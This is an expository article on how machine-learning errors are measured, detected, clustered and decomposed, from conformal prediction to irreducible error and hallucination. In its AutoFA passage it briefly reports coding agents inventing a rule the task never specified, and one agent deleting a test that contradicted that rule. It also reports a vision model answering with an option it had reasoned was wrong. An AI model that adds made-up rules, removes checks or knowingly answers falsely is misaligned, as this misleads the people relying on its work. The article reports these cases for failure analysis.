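Suppose the cutoff is 0.75, so the system returns every label with a probability of at least 0.25. If the model assigns a new image probabilities of 0.45 for pedestrian, 0.35 for cyclist and 0.20 for background, the system returns "pedestrian or cyclist". A car can act on that answer because it should brake for both.

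The method guarantees that the returned set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. If the new image comes from the same source as the 99 calibration images, its strangeness score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The probability that the score falls in the lowest 90 places is therefore 90%, and whenever it does, the correct label is in the set. The guarantee holds regardless of why the model errs or how good it is, though a bad model returns larger sets.

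The 90% is an average over all inputs, and it can hide a large failure. Suppose nine images in ten come from daytime and one in ten from dusk. If the prediction set contains the correct label for 95% of daytime images and only 45% of dusk images, the overall figure is exactly 90%. The guarantee holds even though the prediction set misses the correct label for most dusk images. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 calibration images, a particular system could easily have a coverage of 87% or 93%.

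An engineer can fix the dusk problem by calibrating separately on dusk images, which gives those images their own guarantee, but she has to know beforehand that dusk matters. No method of this kind can guarantee 90% for each individual image without further assumptions, because an image's correct label is either in the set or not.

### Error detectors at run time

A more ambitious safeguard is a second model trained to detect the main model's errors. Researchers often grade such detectors by the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. It suits the task because errors are rare. If the main model is 97% accurate, a detector that never flags an error is right 97% of the time, but its coefficient is 0.

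In *How to build trust in AI systems with misclassification detectors*, Johnsen, De Cauwer and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on a network that reads handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. The detector flagged about 26 of 1,000 test images and scored 0.48. These figures imply that it caught roughly half of the network's 30 or so errors, and that roughly half of its alarms were false. Reading handwritten digits is among the easiest tasks in image recognition. Detectors of this type don't show why a prediction is wrong, which Johnsen and colleagues consider a problem, so they add a search for similar past mistakes. If the network reads a 9 as a 5, a person can look at earlier digits that it wrongly read as 5. They present this search as a way to form hypotheses about the cause, not to test them.

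In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) went further and let the system change its answers. They added two small models that take only an image classifier's scores as input. The first estimates whether the top answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, the second estimates whether the error is serious, such as confusing a benign skin lesion with a malignant one. If so, the system switches to the highest-scoring answer in the other group, which in this example means from benign to malignant or the reverse. The check adds 0.1 milliseconds per image.

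| Task | Error detector's coefficient | Serious errors before | Serious errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog breeds | 0.32 | 1,843 | 1,702 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 220 | 145 |
| Prostate tissue | 0.09 | 191 | 167 |

Even a detector barely better than guessing produced a net improvement. But the 34% drop in errors for skin lesions came entirely from fewer false alarms, as the number of benign lesions that the system called malignant fell from 153 to 75. The number of malignant lesions that it called benign, a mistake that can be fatal, rose from 67 to 70. On prostate tissue, missed cancers fell from 136 to 115.

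Much of the gain on skin lesions did not require an error detector. The original seven-class network separated benign from malignant lesions with 85.5% accuracy, and the full system did so with 90.4%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates also trained a network of the same design on only those two classes, and it reached 89.4%.

### Something simpler to fall back on

Detecting an error helps only if the system can then do something safer. Delseny and colleagues describe a monitor that switches from a neural controller to a conventional one when it detects trouble. The conventional controller performs less well, but engineers can verify it by established methods. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) applies the same reasoning to certification under ISO 26262. Its monitor detects failures and triggers a safe state, so the safety case can rely on the monitor even if the model fails without outward sign.

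Perception errors are harder to contain. Companies use machine learning to find pedestrians because nothing else does it as well, so there is no equally good conventional detector to use as a backup. The fallback has to be a simpler action, such as slowing down or keeping a greater distance.

Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, simulated this for a convoy of vehicles in which a network reads speed-limit signs. A monitor compares the colours of each new image with those of the training images for the sign the network has identified. If the difference is too large to be chance, the monitor marks the reading as unreliable. In one case, the network misread a dark, partly hidden sign and the monitor flagged the reading. The estimated probability of a critical perception failure was then 54%, compared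 with typically 4% without the monitor, and the vehicle fell back to a basic cruise control that keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. The monitor flagged eight of the ten cases in the published demonstration, including two that the network had read correctly. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that the monitor also misses some errors, but they give no overall detection rate, so their demonstration of the fallback doesn't establish how often it would help.

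The case is stronger for trains, because a train can usually stop safely. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) analysed obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. Their design has three units with two channels each, and the system falls back to a safe state unless all three units agree. They calculate fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours at speeds up to 120 km/h, even with cameras alone. This rate depends on the units failing independently, so shared errors would raise it. The rest of the train's safety equipment is conventional and certifiable under existing rail standards. Like Kläs and colleagues, Peleska and colleagues call the network's mistakes systematic and still give them a probability.

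Stopping on a road carries its own risks. Hawkins notes that a car which brakes for a stop sign that isn't there may be hit from behind, and he limits false detections as well as misses. A human fallback can also make things worse. In an example from the Bureau of Indian Standards document, a driver who doesn't know there is black ice on the road is puzzled that the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

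### Confident errors and changing conditions

A threshold can miss errors because a model can give a wrong answer a high score. In the road-sign example, six errors had scores of at least 0.95, so any threshold below 0.95 would have let all six through. The scores may not be real probabilities either. Delseny and colleagues warn that any set of numbers can be rescaled to add up to 1, and that deliberately altered images can make a network give a wrong answer with a very high score.

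Defenders of counting can reply that selective risk already includes these errors. The engineer measures it on labelled images, so the 1% in the table is the error rate of confident answers, whatever the scores mean. If 1% is too high for the task, she can add a safeguard that does not depend on the model's confidence, such as radar.

This is a good reply for the average road user, but a weaker one for somebody who meets the same conditions every day. Unlike a relay that sticks at random, a network with fixed weights repeats its mistakes, so they can fall on the same person again and again. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, and most of the misses happen in front of one dark wall. A woman who crosses there every evening faces a much higher risk than one in 10,000 each time.

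The other main objection is that every measured rate and guarantee in this section depends on future inputs resembling those used to establish it. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 10% at dusk. If 5% of pedestrians appear at dusk in summer, it misses 1.45% overall. If that share rises to 25% in winter, it misses 3.25%, although the model has not changed. A conformal guarantee based on summer images also no longer holds in winter, because a winter image is not equally likely to take any place in a ranking of summer images.

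Theory is of little help here. Delseny and colleagues examine a classic bound on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in use. They calculate that a team would need around 10¹⁵ training examples to bring that gap down to about 0.00001 for a model of typical size. The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same.

In practice, a team can keep measuring. It can restrict the system to tested conditions, watch for unfamiliar inputs, and intervene when the error rate in the field exceeds the budget. The Bureau of Indian Standards document recommends field monitoring of this kind. But a monitor that checks only inputs can't detect when the right answer changes and the inputs don't. In the document's example, a sensor measures the operator's distance from a machine. If somebody speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe becomes dangerous, but the sensor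 readings stay the same. Measuring the error rate again would reveal the change, but this requires correct answers for new cases, and dangerous errors may be so rare that the team has no evidence of them until somebody is hurt.

Some knowledge of causes makes this wait unnecessary. A team that has counted its misses separately for day and dusk can use sunset times to calculate the winter figure of 3.25% in advance, without explaining any individual miss. The summer total of 1.45% is not enough for this calculation.

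## The view that causes belong to kinds of error

An engineer who counts misses separately for day and dusk has sorted errors into kinds. People who take the middle view look for causes at this level. They expect the detector's misses of people in dark clothing at dusk, taken together, to have a cause that engineers can test and remove, though they accept that nobody may ever find out why it missed one particular woman.

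The causes of a group of errors are easier to test than the cause of a single error. For example, retraining with extra dusk images can show that a shortage of them caused many of the misses in a group, even if nobody can say which misses. The definition of a root cause also favours groups, because removing a root cause must prevent similar errors, and engineers can check this only if they know which errors are similar.

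The hard part is finding groups that nobody thought of in advance.

### Rules that predict errors

The simplest method needs a table with one row for each test example. The columns record features such as time of day, clothing and distance, and whether the model was wrong. An algorithm such as a decision tree picks the feature that best separates errors from correct outputs, splits the table on it, and then splits each part again. The output is a list of rules with their error rates, as in this invented example:

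| Group | People | Missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 400 | 4% |
| At dusk | 1,000 | 210 | 21% |
| At dusk in dark clothing | 500 | 150 | 30% |
| Everyone not at dusk in dark clothing | 9,500 | 250 | 2.6% |

This suits models whose inputs are already columns, such as age and income. For images, somebody has to record the features first, and the rules can include only those features. If the table has no column for parked vans, the algorithm can't detect that they matter.

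A simulator avoids this problem because its settings are known for every image it produces. *Supporting Safety Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Automated Debugging and Repair* (Fahmy, 2023), a thesis written with the company IEE, describes a simulator-based method called SEDE. It starts from a group of similar real images on which a network fails. A search algorithm then varies the simulator's settings to produce similar images, including some that the network gets right and some that it gets wrong. A rule learner finds which settings distinguish the failures. It might find, for example, that the network fails when the head is turned by more than 40 degrees and the light comes from the left.

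Fahmy applied SEDE to 26 groups of errors. He tested the rules by comparing the network's accuracy under the conditions they describe with its accuracy across all settings. This is the right comparison because if a rule only described a few old failures, accuracy would not be low under its conditions.

### Clustering by the network's activations

Another of Fahmy's methods, HUDD, needs neither recorded features nor a simulator. It groups failing images by how the network processed them.

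1. The engineer runs the network on test images and keeps the ones it gets wrong.
2. For each of these images, a program works backwards from the output and calculates how much each neuron contributed to it. The result is a heatmap. In one head-pose example, the heatmap showed that the mouth had a large influence.
3. The program groups images with similar heatmaps. It chooses the number of groups by finding the point after which more groups bring little improvement.
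4. The engineer looks at the images in each group and decides what they have in common.

Fahmy calls the groups root cause clusters. The name overstates the result, because the program only outputs sets of images and the engineer still has to supply the explanation.

To test such methods, Fahmy introduced known failure scenarios and tried many combinations of techniques for describing, simplifying and grouping the images. He measured purity, the share of a cluster's images that come from the same scenario, and coverage, the share of scenarios that the clusters capture. Some combinations reached average purity above 90%, and some reached coverage above 90%. So clustering can recover failures whose origin is known.

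The combination he singles out as best when comparing common and rare scenarios did not use the failing network's neurons. It described each image with VGG16, a general-purpose image network that other researchers had trained for a different task. Such clusters group failures whose images VGG16 represents similarly. That similarity may be enough for an engineer to recognise a pattern, but it is not evidence that the failing network went wrong in the same way each time.

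### Slice discovery

Both kinds of clustering are limited because they start only from errors. In the table above, 190 of the 400 misses happened by day, so a program given only the misses would find nearly as many from daytime as from dusk. It could not detect that a person at dusk was ten times as likely to be missed as a person by day.

Slice discovery also includes the correct outputs. A slice is a subset of the data whose members share a feature, and the aim is to find slices with high error rates even if nobody has recorded that feature. The input is a set of labelled test images and the model's output for each. In a common version, a second network, trained on images and their captions, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that images with similar content get similar embeddings. The program then groups images by the similarity of their embeddings and the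 kind of mistake the model makes on them, and ranks the groups by error rate. The second network can also turn phrases into embeddings, so the program can describe each group with the closest phrase, such as "a person in dark clothes at dusk".

Researchers usually test such programs by creating a weakness on purpose. They might train a detector on data from which they have removed most images of people in dark coats at dusk, then check whether such images fill the top-ranked slice. They know the right answer in advance, but an artificial gap is cleaner than most real weaknesses. Researchers also need to test the phrase that describes the slice, using new images that fit it. If the model misses 30% of people in the slice but only 5% in the new images, the phrase describes the slice's images accurately but misidentifies the model's weakness.

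### Language models that sort errors

Wrong answers in text are harder to compare by appearance, because two answers about different subjects can contain the same mistake. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to read the answers. Its method, ErrorMap, gives this analyst model the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and correct answers from other models. The analyst model lists the steps a correct answer requires, checks the wrong answer against each, and gives the first major error a short label. A language model then merges the labels into broader categories, revises these as it reads more labels, and assigns every error to one of them. It can then divide each category in the same way.

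Ashury-Tahan and colleagues ran ErrorMap on about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. The result, ErrorAtlas, sorts errors into 17 categories. The most common is logical reasoning errors, followed by missing required elements, where an answer leaves out something the question asked for. On three benchmarks meant to test difficult reasoning or knowledge, about 44% of the errors, including slips such as miscounting, had little to do with reasoning.

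The categories covered 95.2% of the errors. To check the assignments, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues showed another language model an error with two labels, the assigned one and one picked at random from the other categories. The model chose the assigned label 92% of the time.

This figure shows that the labels are usually reasonable, but it is weak evidence that they are the best ones. Suppose that four of the 17 categories are plausible for each error, and that ErrorMap picks one of the four at random. Of the 16 other labels, 13 are clearly wrong and three are as good as the assigned one. A judge that rejects the clearly wrong labels and otherwise guesses would choose the assigned label in 13/16 + 3/32 of cases, or 91%.

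ErrorMap's labels can also be compared with human judgement. The MMLU-Pro benchmark paper reports a manual analysis of errors by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which attributed 39% to reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation. ErrorMap produced a similar distribution. But similar totals are weak evidence that individual labels are correct, because two people could each attribute 39 out of 100 errors to reasoning without picking any of the same errors.

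*Verifying the Verifiers* reports agreement on individual cases for a narrower task. Its categories separate a coding agent's own errors from defects in the test, such as an ambiguous specification or a broken environment. Human annotation of 158 cases gave a kappa above 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People can apparently agree well on whether the agent or the test was at fault, which is an easier question than what made the agent fail.

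### From a category to a mechanism

Broad categories cover most errors but may not help anyone fix them. The label "missing required element" describes what is wrong with an answer but doesn't explain why the model left something out. Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an article by an AI writer, reports an extreme case in which a fixed set of categories put 89% of failures on BabyVision, a test of visual understanding, under "observation failure". That label means little more than that the model misread the picture.

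In November 2026, the chip company NVIDIA released AutoFA, a tool meant to be more specific. It first sorts failures into known categories (Park 2026, *AutoFA*). A coding agent then reads the records of the model's reasoning and actions, proposes patterns that recur in many of them, and writes a short program to detect each pattern. Engineers can run the same programs on the next version of the model to see whether a pattern has become rarer.

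In a question about a scientific chart from the CharXiv benchmark, NVIDIA's model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had to name the line that always stays above the others. It correctly worked out that no line does, because the blue one overtakes the yellow one. It then reasoned that benchmark questions usually expect a line, and answered yellow in all three attempts. NVIDIA found that this pattern of giving a conventional answer accounted for 21% of the failures on CharXiv and 26% of those on another benchmark, BabyVision.

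In another pattern, coding agents invented rules. One task asked for a way to change one character of a string, but didn't specify what should happen if the position was negative. Negative positions caused errors in arrays, so the model GLM-5.3 applied the same rule to strings. It wrote a test that contradicted this rule, deleted the test, and then failed a hidden test of the same behaviour. Kimi K3 invented the same rule on the same task. The pattern accounted for 9 of GLM-5.3's 35 failures on the benchmark and 10 of Kimi K3's 47.

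NVIDIA used 4,110 failures of the Nemotron model to compare AutoFA with an agent that wrote its detection programs in a single pass. AutoFA found 31 patterns that met NVIDIA's quality criteria, and the simpler agent found one. NVIDIA chose both the data and the judge. Barlark adds that AutoFA's descriptions matched the model's behaviour in 78 to 90% of reviewed cases and the simpler agent's in 60 to 69%, but that the two tied at 0.75 when NVIDIA pooled all four benchmarks.

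Such tools can also rank differently depending on how they are graded. Scale Labs, which develops its own reports on agents' failures, found that different systems often scored best on coverage of known failures, quality of evidence and effect on the agent's performance. It proposes four kinds of test. In one, engineers use a report to change the software around the agent, then measure the results on new tasks.

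### When a shared feature is not the cause

A group's members can share a feature that has nothing to do with why they failed. In the invented example, the detector missed 30% of people in dark clothing at dusk and 12% of people in light clothing. Suppose an engineer splits both groups by distance.

| Clothing at dusk | Missed far from the camera | Missed near the camera | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
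| Dark | 144 of 400 (36%) | 6 of 100 (6%) | 150 of 500 (30%) |
| Light | 36 of 100 (36%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 60 of 500 (12%) |

At any given distance, clothing makes no difference. People in dark clothing happened to be farther away, perhaps because one team filmed on a country road in winter. The rule about dark clothing still correctly describes this test set, but it would lead the engineers to collect the wrong images.

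AutoFA's chart example has the same gap, because the tool found the habit but not its origin. NVIDIA suspects that the habit comes from training data in which "none" and "cannot tell" are almost never the right answers. This sensible guess suggests adding examples with those answers rather than more charts of the usual kind. According to Barlark, NVIDIA plans to link failures to the training data and rewards behind them but has not yet done so.

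Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It examines why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex did worse than the older GPT-5 Codex on agent tasks in a computer terminal. In Transluce's own runs, the newer model scored 11.4 percentage points lower. It also ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older model, and its instructions did not mention a time limit. On the tasks where neither model ran out of time, the newer model scored 7 points higher.

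Time limits are therefore a likely cause, though filtering is weaker evidence than an experiment because the remaining tasks may suit the newer model for some other reason. Rerunning both models without the limit would test the explanation directly.

Defenders of the middle view can answer that groups make such experiments possible. An engineer can recolour the coats in 200 images, leave everything else alone, and see whether colour matters. Defenders can also say that a feature can be useful for a safeguard without being a cause. If misses are common at dusk for whatever reason, a car that slows down at dusk is safer. But the safeguard works only while the feature and the errors still occur together. A rule about dark clothing would protect the wrong people as soon as the cars moved to a road where the distant people wore light clothing.

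### Patterns that arise by chance

Many clustering programs return groups whether or not the data contain any. An engineer who asks for ten clusters of errors gets ten, and a person who looks through a dozen pictures will usually find something they have in common.

Searching for rules has the same problem. With 30 yes-or-no features there are 435 pairs of features, and each pair can take four combinations of values, which makes 1,740 possible rules. Even if none of the features were related to errors, about 17 rules would pass a statistical test with a 1% false positive rate.

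The remedy is to find groups in one set of data and test them on another. Suppose a new test set contains 200 people in dark clothing at dusk. If the rule holds, the detector should miss about 60 of them. If the pattern was a fluke and the detector misses these people no more often than anyone else, it should miss about eight. This test can refute a rule stated in advance or one of AutoFA's detection programs, but not a named set of pictures. Even a real group will often have a lower error rate on new data, because engineers tend to select groups whose error rates were inflated by chance.

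New data do not settle whether the feature is a cause. If the second test set also comes from the country road, people in dark clothing will again be farther away, so the wrong rule will pass the test.

### Errors that belong to no group

Rare errors are the most serious difficulty for this view. Suppose one kind of failure occurs once in 100,000 scenes and the team tests 50,000. The team has about a 9% chance of seeing it at least twice, and two examples are hardly enough to form a group. The team can put such errors into a broader category, but a category like "unusual scenes" doesn't point to anything an engineer could change.

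Sometimes a team can build a group of similar cases around a single error. It can recreate the woman and the van in a simulator and produce 500 versions of the scene with different coats, distances and light. If most of the misses occur when her coat is nearly as dark as the van, the team has a rule to test on real images. This works only if the simulator reproduces whatever caused the original miss. If the cause was an odd reflection that nobody thought to simulate, the detector may find her in all 500 versions.

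Errors that come from training randomness are even harder to group, because a group defined by a model's scattered mistakes may not exist after the model is retrained. A team can still count these errors and contain them with safeguards.

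## How much error no model could have avoided

The irreducible error, or floor, is the lowest error rate any model could achieve. Suppose a detector misses 4% of pedestrians. If the best possible detector would miss 3.5%, looking for the causes of the misses can help very little, but if it would miss 0.1%, almost all of the misses are avoidable.

### Splitting the error of a numerical prediction

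The calculation is simplest when a model predicts a number and its error is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome. Take the school grades that Lundberg and colleagues studied. Let Y be a child's grade average, f the model's prediction, and m the average for all children whose records are identical to that child's. Then

Y − f = (Y − m) + (m − f)

and squaring both sides gives

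(Y − f)² = (Y − m)² + (m − f)² + 2(Y − m)(m − f)

Now average over all the children with identical records. The model makes the same prediction for each of them, so m − f is constant, while Y − m averages zero because m is their mean. The last term disappears, which leaves

expected squared error = average of (Y − m)² + (m − f)²

The first part is the irreducible error, the spread of grades among children the model can't tell apart. The second is the learning error, which would be zero if the model predicted m.

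The same trick splits the learning error. Suppose a team trains many models on different samples of children, and let g be their average prediction. Then

expected learning error = (m − g)² + average of (g − f)²

Here (m − g)² is the bias, the error of the average prediction. The other term is the variance, which measures how far the individual models' predictions scatter around that average.

Suppose a third of the children with a particular record have a grade average of 2, a third have 3 and a third have 4, so m is 3. Three models predict 2.2, 2.5 and 2.8, so g is 2.5. The irreducible error is 0.67, the bias is 0.25 and the variance is 0.06, for a total of 0.98. A more flexible model would usually lower the bias, and more training cases would usually lower the variance. Averaging the three predictions would remove the variance and leave 0.92. None of these steps would change the irreducible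 error of 0.67.

Models' predictions can vary because the models were trained on different samples or because of randomness in training on the same sample. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) gives a formula that separates the two effects. A team that changes only the random seed measures only the effect of training randomness, so it will usually underestimate the total variance.

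### Right-or-wrong answers

A detector either finds the woman at dusk or misses her, so there is no distance to square. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, adapts the split to such cases. For a given input, the optimal prediction is the most likely label, and the main prediction is the one that retrained models make most often. Noise (N) is the probability that the label differs from the optimal prediction. Bias (B) is 0 if the main prediction is optimal and 1 if it isn't. Variance (V) is the share of models that depart from the main prediction. When there are two possible labels,

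expected error = c₁N + B + c₂V

where c₁ is twice the share of models that make the optimal prediction, minus 1. The other multiplier, c₂, is 1 if the main prediction is optimal and −1 if it isn't.

Suppose that for some input the correct label is 1 with probability 0.8, and that 7 of 10 retrained models predict 1. The optimal and main predictions are both 1, so N is 0.2, B is 0 and V is 0.3. The multiplier c₁ is 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and the expected error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.38.

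A direct count gives the same answer. In 100 typical pairings of a model with a case, the results would be:

| | Correct label is 1 | Correct label is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts 1 | 56 correct | 14 errors |
| Model predicts 0 | 24 errors | 6 correct |

There are 38 errors in 100 predictions. A model that always predicted 1 would make 20, and no model could make fewer on average. The minimum expected error rate is therefore 0.20, and the excess is 0.18. Noise adds only 0.08 in Domingos's formula, less than this minimum, because models that predict 0 are right whenever the less likely label occurs.

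Disagreement between models can reduce the error. If only 3 of the 10 models predicted 1, the main prediction would be wrong and the expected error would be −0.4 × 0.2 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.62. If all ten predicted 0, it would be 0.80. A majority vote would therefore cut the error from 0.38 to 0.20 in the original example, but raise it from 0.62 to 0.80 in this one. Not every way of scoring errors allows the error to be split into parts that add up. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) describes the exact conditions for such a split as an open question.

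### The floor is an average, not a set of errors

The best model would make only 14 of the 38 errors and avoid the other 24. It would also make six errors that the actual models avoided only by luck, for a total of 20. The excess of 18 is the difference between 24 and 6 and doesn't correspond to any particular 18 errors, so the table doesn't support calling 20 of the 38 errors irreducible and the other 18 avoidable.

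With fixed weights, each of the ten models gives the same answer to this input every time. Seven are therefore wrong 20% of the time and three are wrong 80% of the time, and none has an error rate of 0.38. No model could do better on this input than the seven, but a company that deployed one of the other three could cut its errors here by three quarters by switching to one of them.

An engineer who knew that the label had a 0.8 probability of being 1 could check whether the best model would have made the same error. If her model predicted 1 and the label was 0, the best model would have been wrong too. But she has only one label for the case, and a label of 0 rules out only a probability of exactly 1. To learn the probability, she needs many cases with the same input or some substitute for them.

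### Estimating the floor

Researchers usually estimate the lowest possible error rate by asking several people to label each image. If eight out of ten annotators see a pedestrian and two don't, the estimate for that image is 0.2. The average over all images is the estimate for the task.

With few annotators, the estimate of unavoidable error is too low on average. Suppose each annotator independently answers 1 with probability 0.8. Three annotators all agree 52% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Otherwise one disagrees with the other two, which gives 0.33. The average estimate is therefore 0.16, when the true value is 0.20. With one annotator per image, as in many datasets, the estimate is always zero.

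Disagreement among people may also be a poor measure of irreducible error. Annotators can disagree because one of them was careless, which raises the estimate, or they can all miss the same figure, which lowers it. A network might also detect differences between pixels that are too faint for people to see, which would make its minimum error lower than human disagreement suggests. Some outcomes can't be labelled repeatedly. For example, each child in the grades study had only one grade average at age 15.

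Soft labels record a probability for each image instead of a yes or no. With two classes, the lowest error rate any model could achieve is the smaller class probability, averaged over all images. If four images have pedestrian probabilities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the smaller probabilities are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the lowest possible error rate is 0.2. This calculation doesn't require a model, but the probabilities have to be accurate, because errors in them don't cancel out. If an image's true probability is 0.5 and annotators write 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, the smaller probability is 0.4 either way, so the estimate is too low.

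Irreducible error can't be higher than the error of any existing model, apart from sampling error. In the contest to predict children's grades, the best entry had 19% less squared error than always predicting the average, so the irreducible error is at most about 81% of that baseline's error, and it could be much lower.

A very simple classifier that copies the label of the most similar training example can provide a lower bound on the floor. With unlimited data, that example would have practically the same input, so the classifier would be wrong whenever two independent labels for one input differed. In the example with a probability of 0.8, this happens in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of cases. For two classes, this rate always lies between the floor and twice the floor, so a team that measured 32% could conclude that the floor was between 16% and 32%. But in a finite dataset, the most similar example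 may not be very similar. This usually raises the classifier's error rate, and half of that rate may then be higher than the true floor.

Because noise is hard to measure, researchers often don't separate it from bias. Domingos's own program for the calculation, *Bias-Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss* (2000), assumes there is no noise. *Bias-Variance Decompositions for Margin Losses* (2022) recommends keeping noise and bias in a single term in practice. A team that follows either approach may read high bias as a fault in its model when the cause is ambiguous images.

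### Changing the task changes the floor

Even a perfect estimate applies only to one set of inputs and one definition of the outcome. Suppose that 100 dark patches look identical to an ordinary camera, and that 80 are pedestrians, 12 are cyclists and 8 are shadows. An infrared camera registers warmth from all the cyclists and from 76 of the pedestrians, but from none of the shadows. The engineers can also choose whether the detector must pick out pedestrians or anyone on foot or on a bicycle. The best possible error rates are:

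| Inputs | Task: pedestrian or not | Task: any person or not |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary camera | 20% | 8% |
| Ordinary and infrared camera | 16% | 4% |

Together, the two changes lower the floor by four fifths, even though the street is the same. The new definition helps more than the new camera because most of the original 20% came from cyclists. It is also cheaper, and it may not reduce safety if the car should brake for both classes.

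Extra features, such as the infrared readings, can also raise the learning error, as Lundberg and colleagues point out. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) illustrates this with two classes that overlap when plotted by one feature. Adding a second feature separates them but leaves more empty space where the model has no examples. In the grades study, a model with 1,000 features and all of their pairs would have 500,500 numbers to estimate from 2,121 children. New features can therefore reduce the error that no model could avoid and still make the actual predictions worse.

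### The dispute over aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers have tried to make models estimate the two kinds of error for each input. They call uncertainty due to chance in the data aleatoric and uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge epistemic. A common method trains several models and applies the formula

total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement between them

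It treats the first term on the right as aleatoric and the second as epistemic. Suppose two models estimate the probability that an image contains a pedestrian. If both give 0.5, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives 0 and the other gives 1, each prediction is certain, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. The average prediction is 0.5 in both cases, so total uncertainty is the same. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026), common epistemic scores estimate a model's excess error over the best possible predictor. In the example above, that excess was 0.18.

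In 2025 and 2026 several groups argued that the scores don't work, or that the distinction is confused. If the scores did work, an engineer could use them to decide whether to collect more data or buy a better sensor.

*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that accepted definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. If the two earlier models, which give 0 and 1, are the only ones that fit the data, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum when it is defined as disagreement between models. It is close to zero when it is defined as the number of models that still fit, because only two do. The paper also cites an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 for all twelve methods tested. Inputs that scored high on one tended to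 score high on the other, so having both scores would give the engineer little help with her decision.

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue that the confusion arises because researchers use two terms, "aleatoric" and "epistemic", for four quantities: how uncertain a model is, how much that uncertainty would fall with more data, how well the model performs and how much the data vary. They add that the usual formula only estimates the effect of unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off when the model has seen little data.

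A model that is too simple can make avoidable error look irreducible. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that existing methods overlook bias, so they overestimate aleatoric uncertainty and underestimate epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues show a similar effect on an artificial task with known true probabilities. With 20,000 training examples, networks with one or two hidden units were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data would not have helped, so the extra uncertainty looked like noise in the data, but it disappeared with wider networks.

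Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the common measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its common definition as uncertainty that more training data would remove. The proof uses two places. In the first, labels are fair coin flips, and in the second, every label is the same but nobody knows whether it is 0 or 1. A model trained only on data from the first place must predict a label in the second. The measure counts all the uncertainty about that label as epistemic, but one example from the second place would remove it and more examples from the first would not reduce it. Young therefore adds a third category for uncertainty that a team can remove only by collecting data from somewhere else. A detector trained only in daylight may have this kind of uncertainty at dusk.

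Young also shows that disagreement between retrained models can be a poor measure of their uncertainty. Under some kinds of training, the models converge on the same prediction, so the disagreement falls to zero although the uncertainty remains. Under others, the disagreement reflects the random starting weights, and its size depends on a setting the engineer chose. In the earlier example, the 7-to-3 split accurately measures how much that training procedure varies, but it doesn't establish how much anyone could know about the input.

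Alamri and colleagues describe a 2026 paper in which Sale and colleagues defend the distinction, arguing that its alleged failures belong to particular mathematical frameworks. In their view, what counts as reducible depends on whether the stated setup allows the data, the features or the type of model to change. There is also some experimental support for separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026), the epistemic estimates tracked the model's confusion and the aleatoric estimates tracked human disagreement, but the aleatoric result held only for datasets that recorded such disagreement.

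The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Alamri and colleagues, Young and the defenders all hold that uncertainty is reducible only relative to some stated change, so an engineer who calls an error irreducible should say what she is holding fixed. The practical criticism is harder to answer, because methods that use only a model's own outputs can't reliably separate unavoidable error from avoidable error. The best evidence that they can comes from datasets where people had already labelled the same cases several times.

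### Facts that appear once in training

Language models make many errors on unambiguous questions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. The question has one correct answer, so the noise is zero. But birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer a person's birthday from other people's if it wasn't in the training data.

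Kalai and colleagues argue that such errors are unavoidable for a model that has learned the patterns of its training text well and always answers. Suppose that 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. If any of these had been left out, the model would have had no record of that birthday. A standard statistical estimate therefore gives the next birthday fact from the same source about a 20% chance of being missing from the text. A model that imitates the source will state birthdays missing from the text about as often, and nearly all of these will be wrong because there are 364 wrong dates for every right one. The model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong, even if the training text contains no mistakes.

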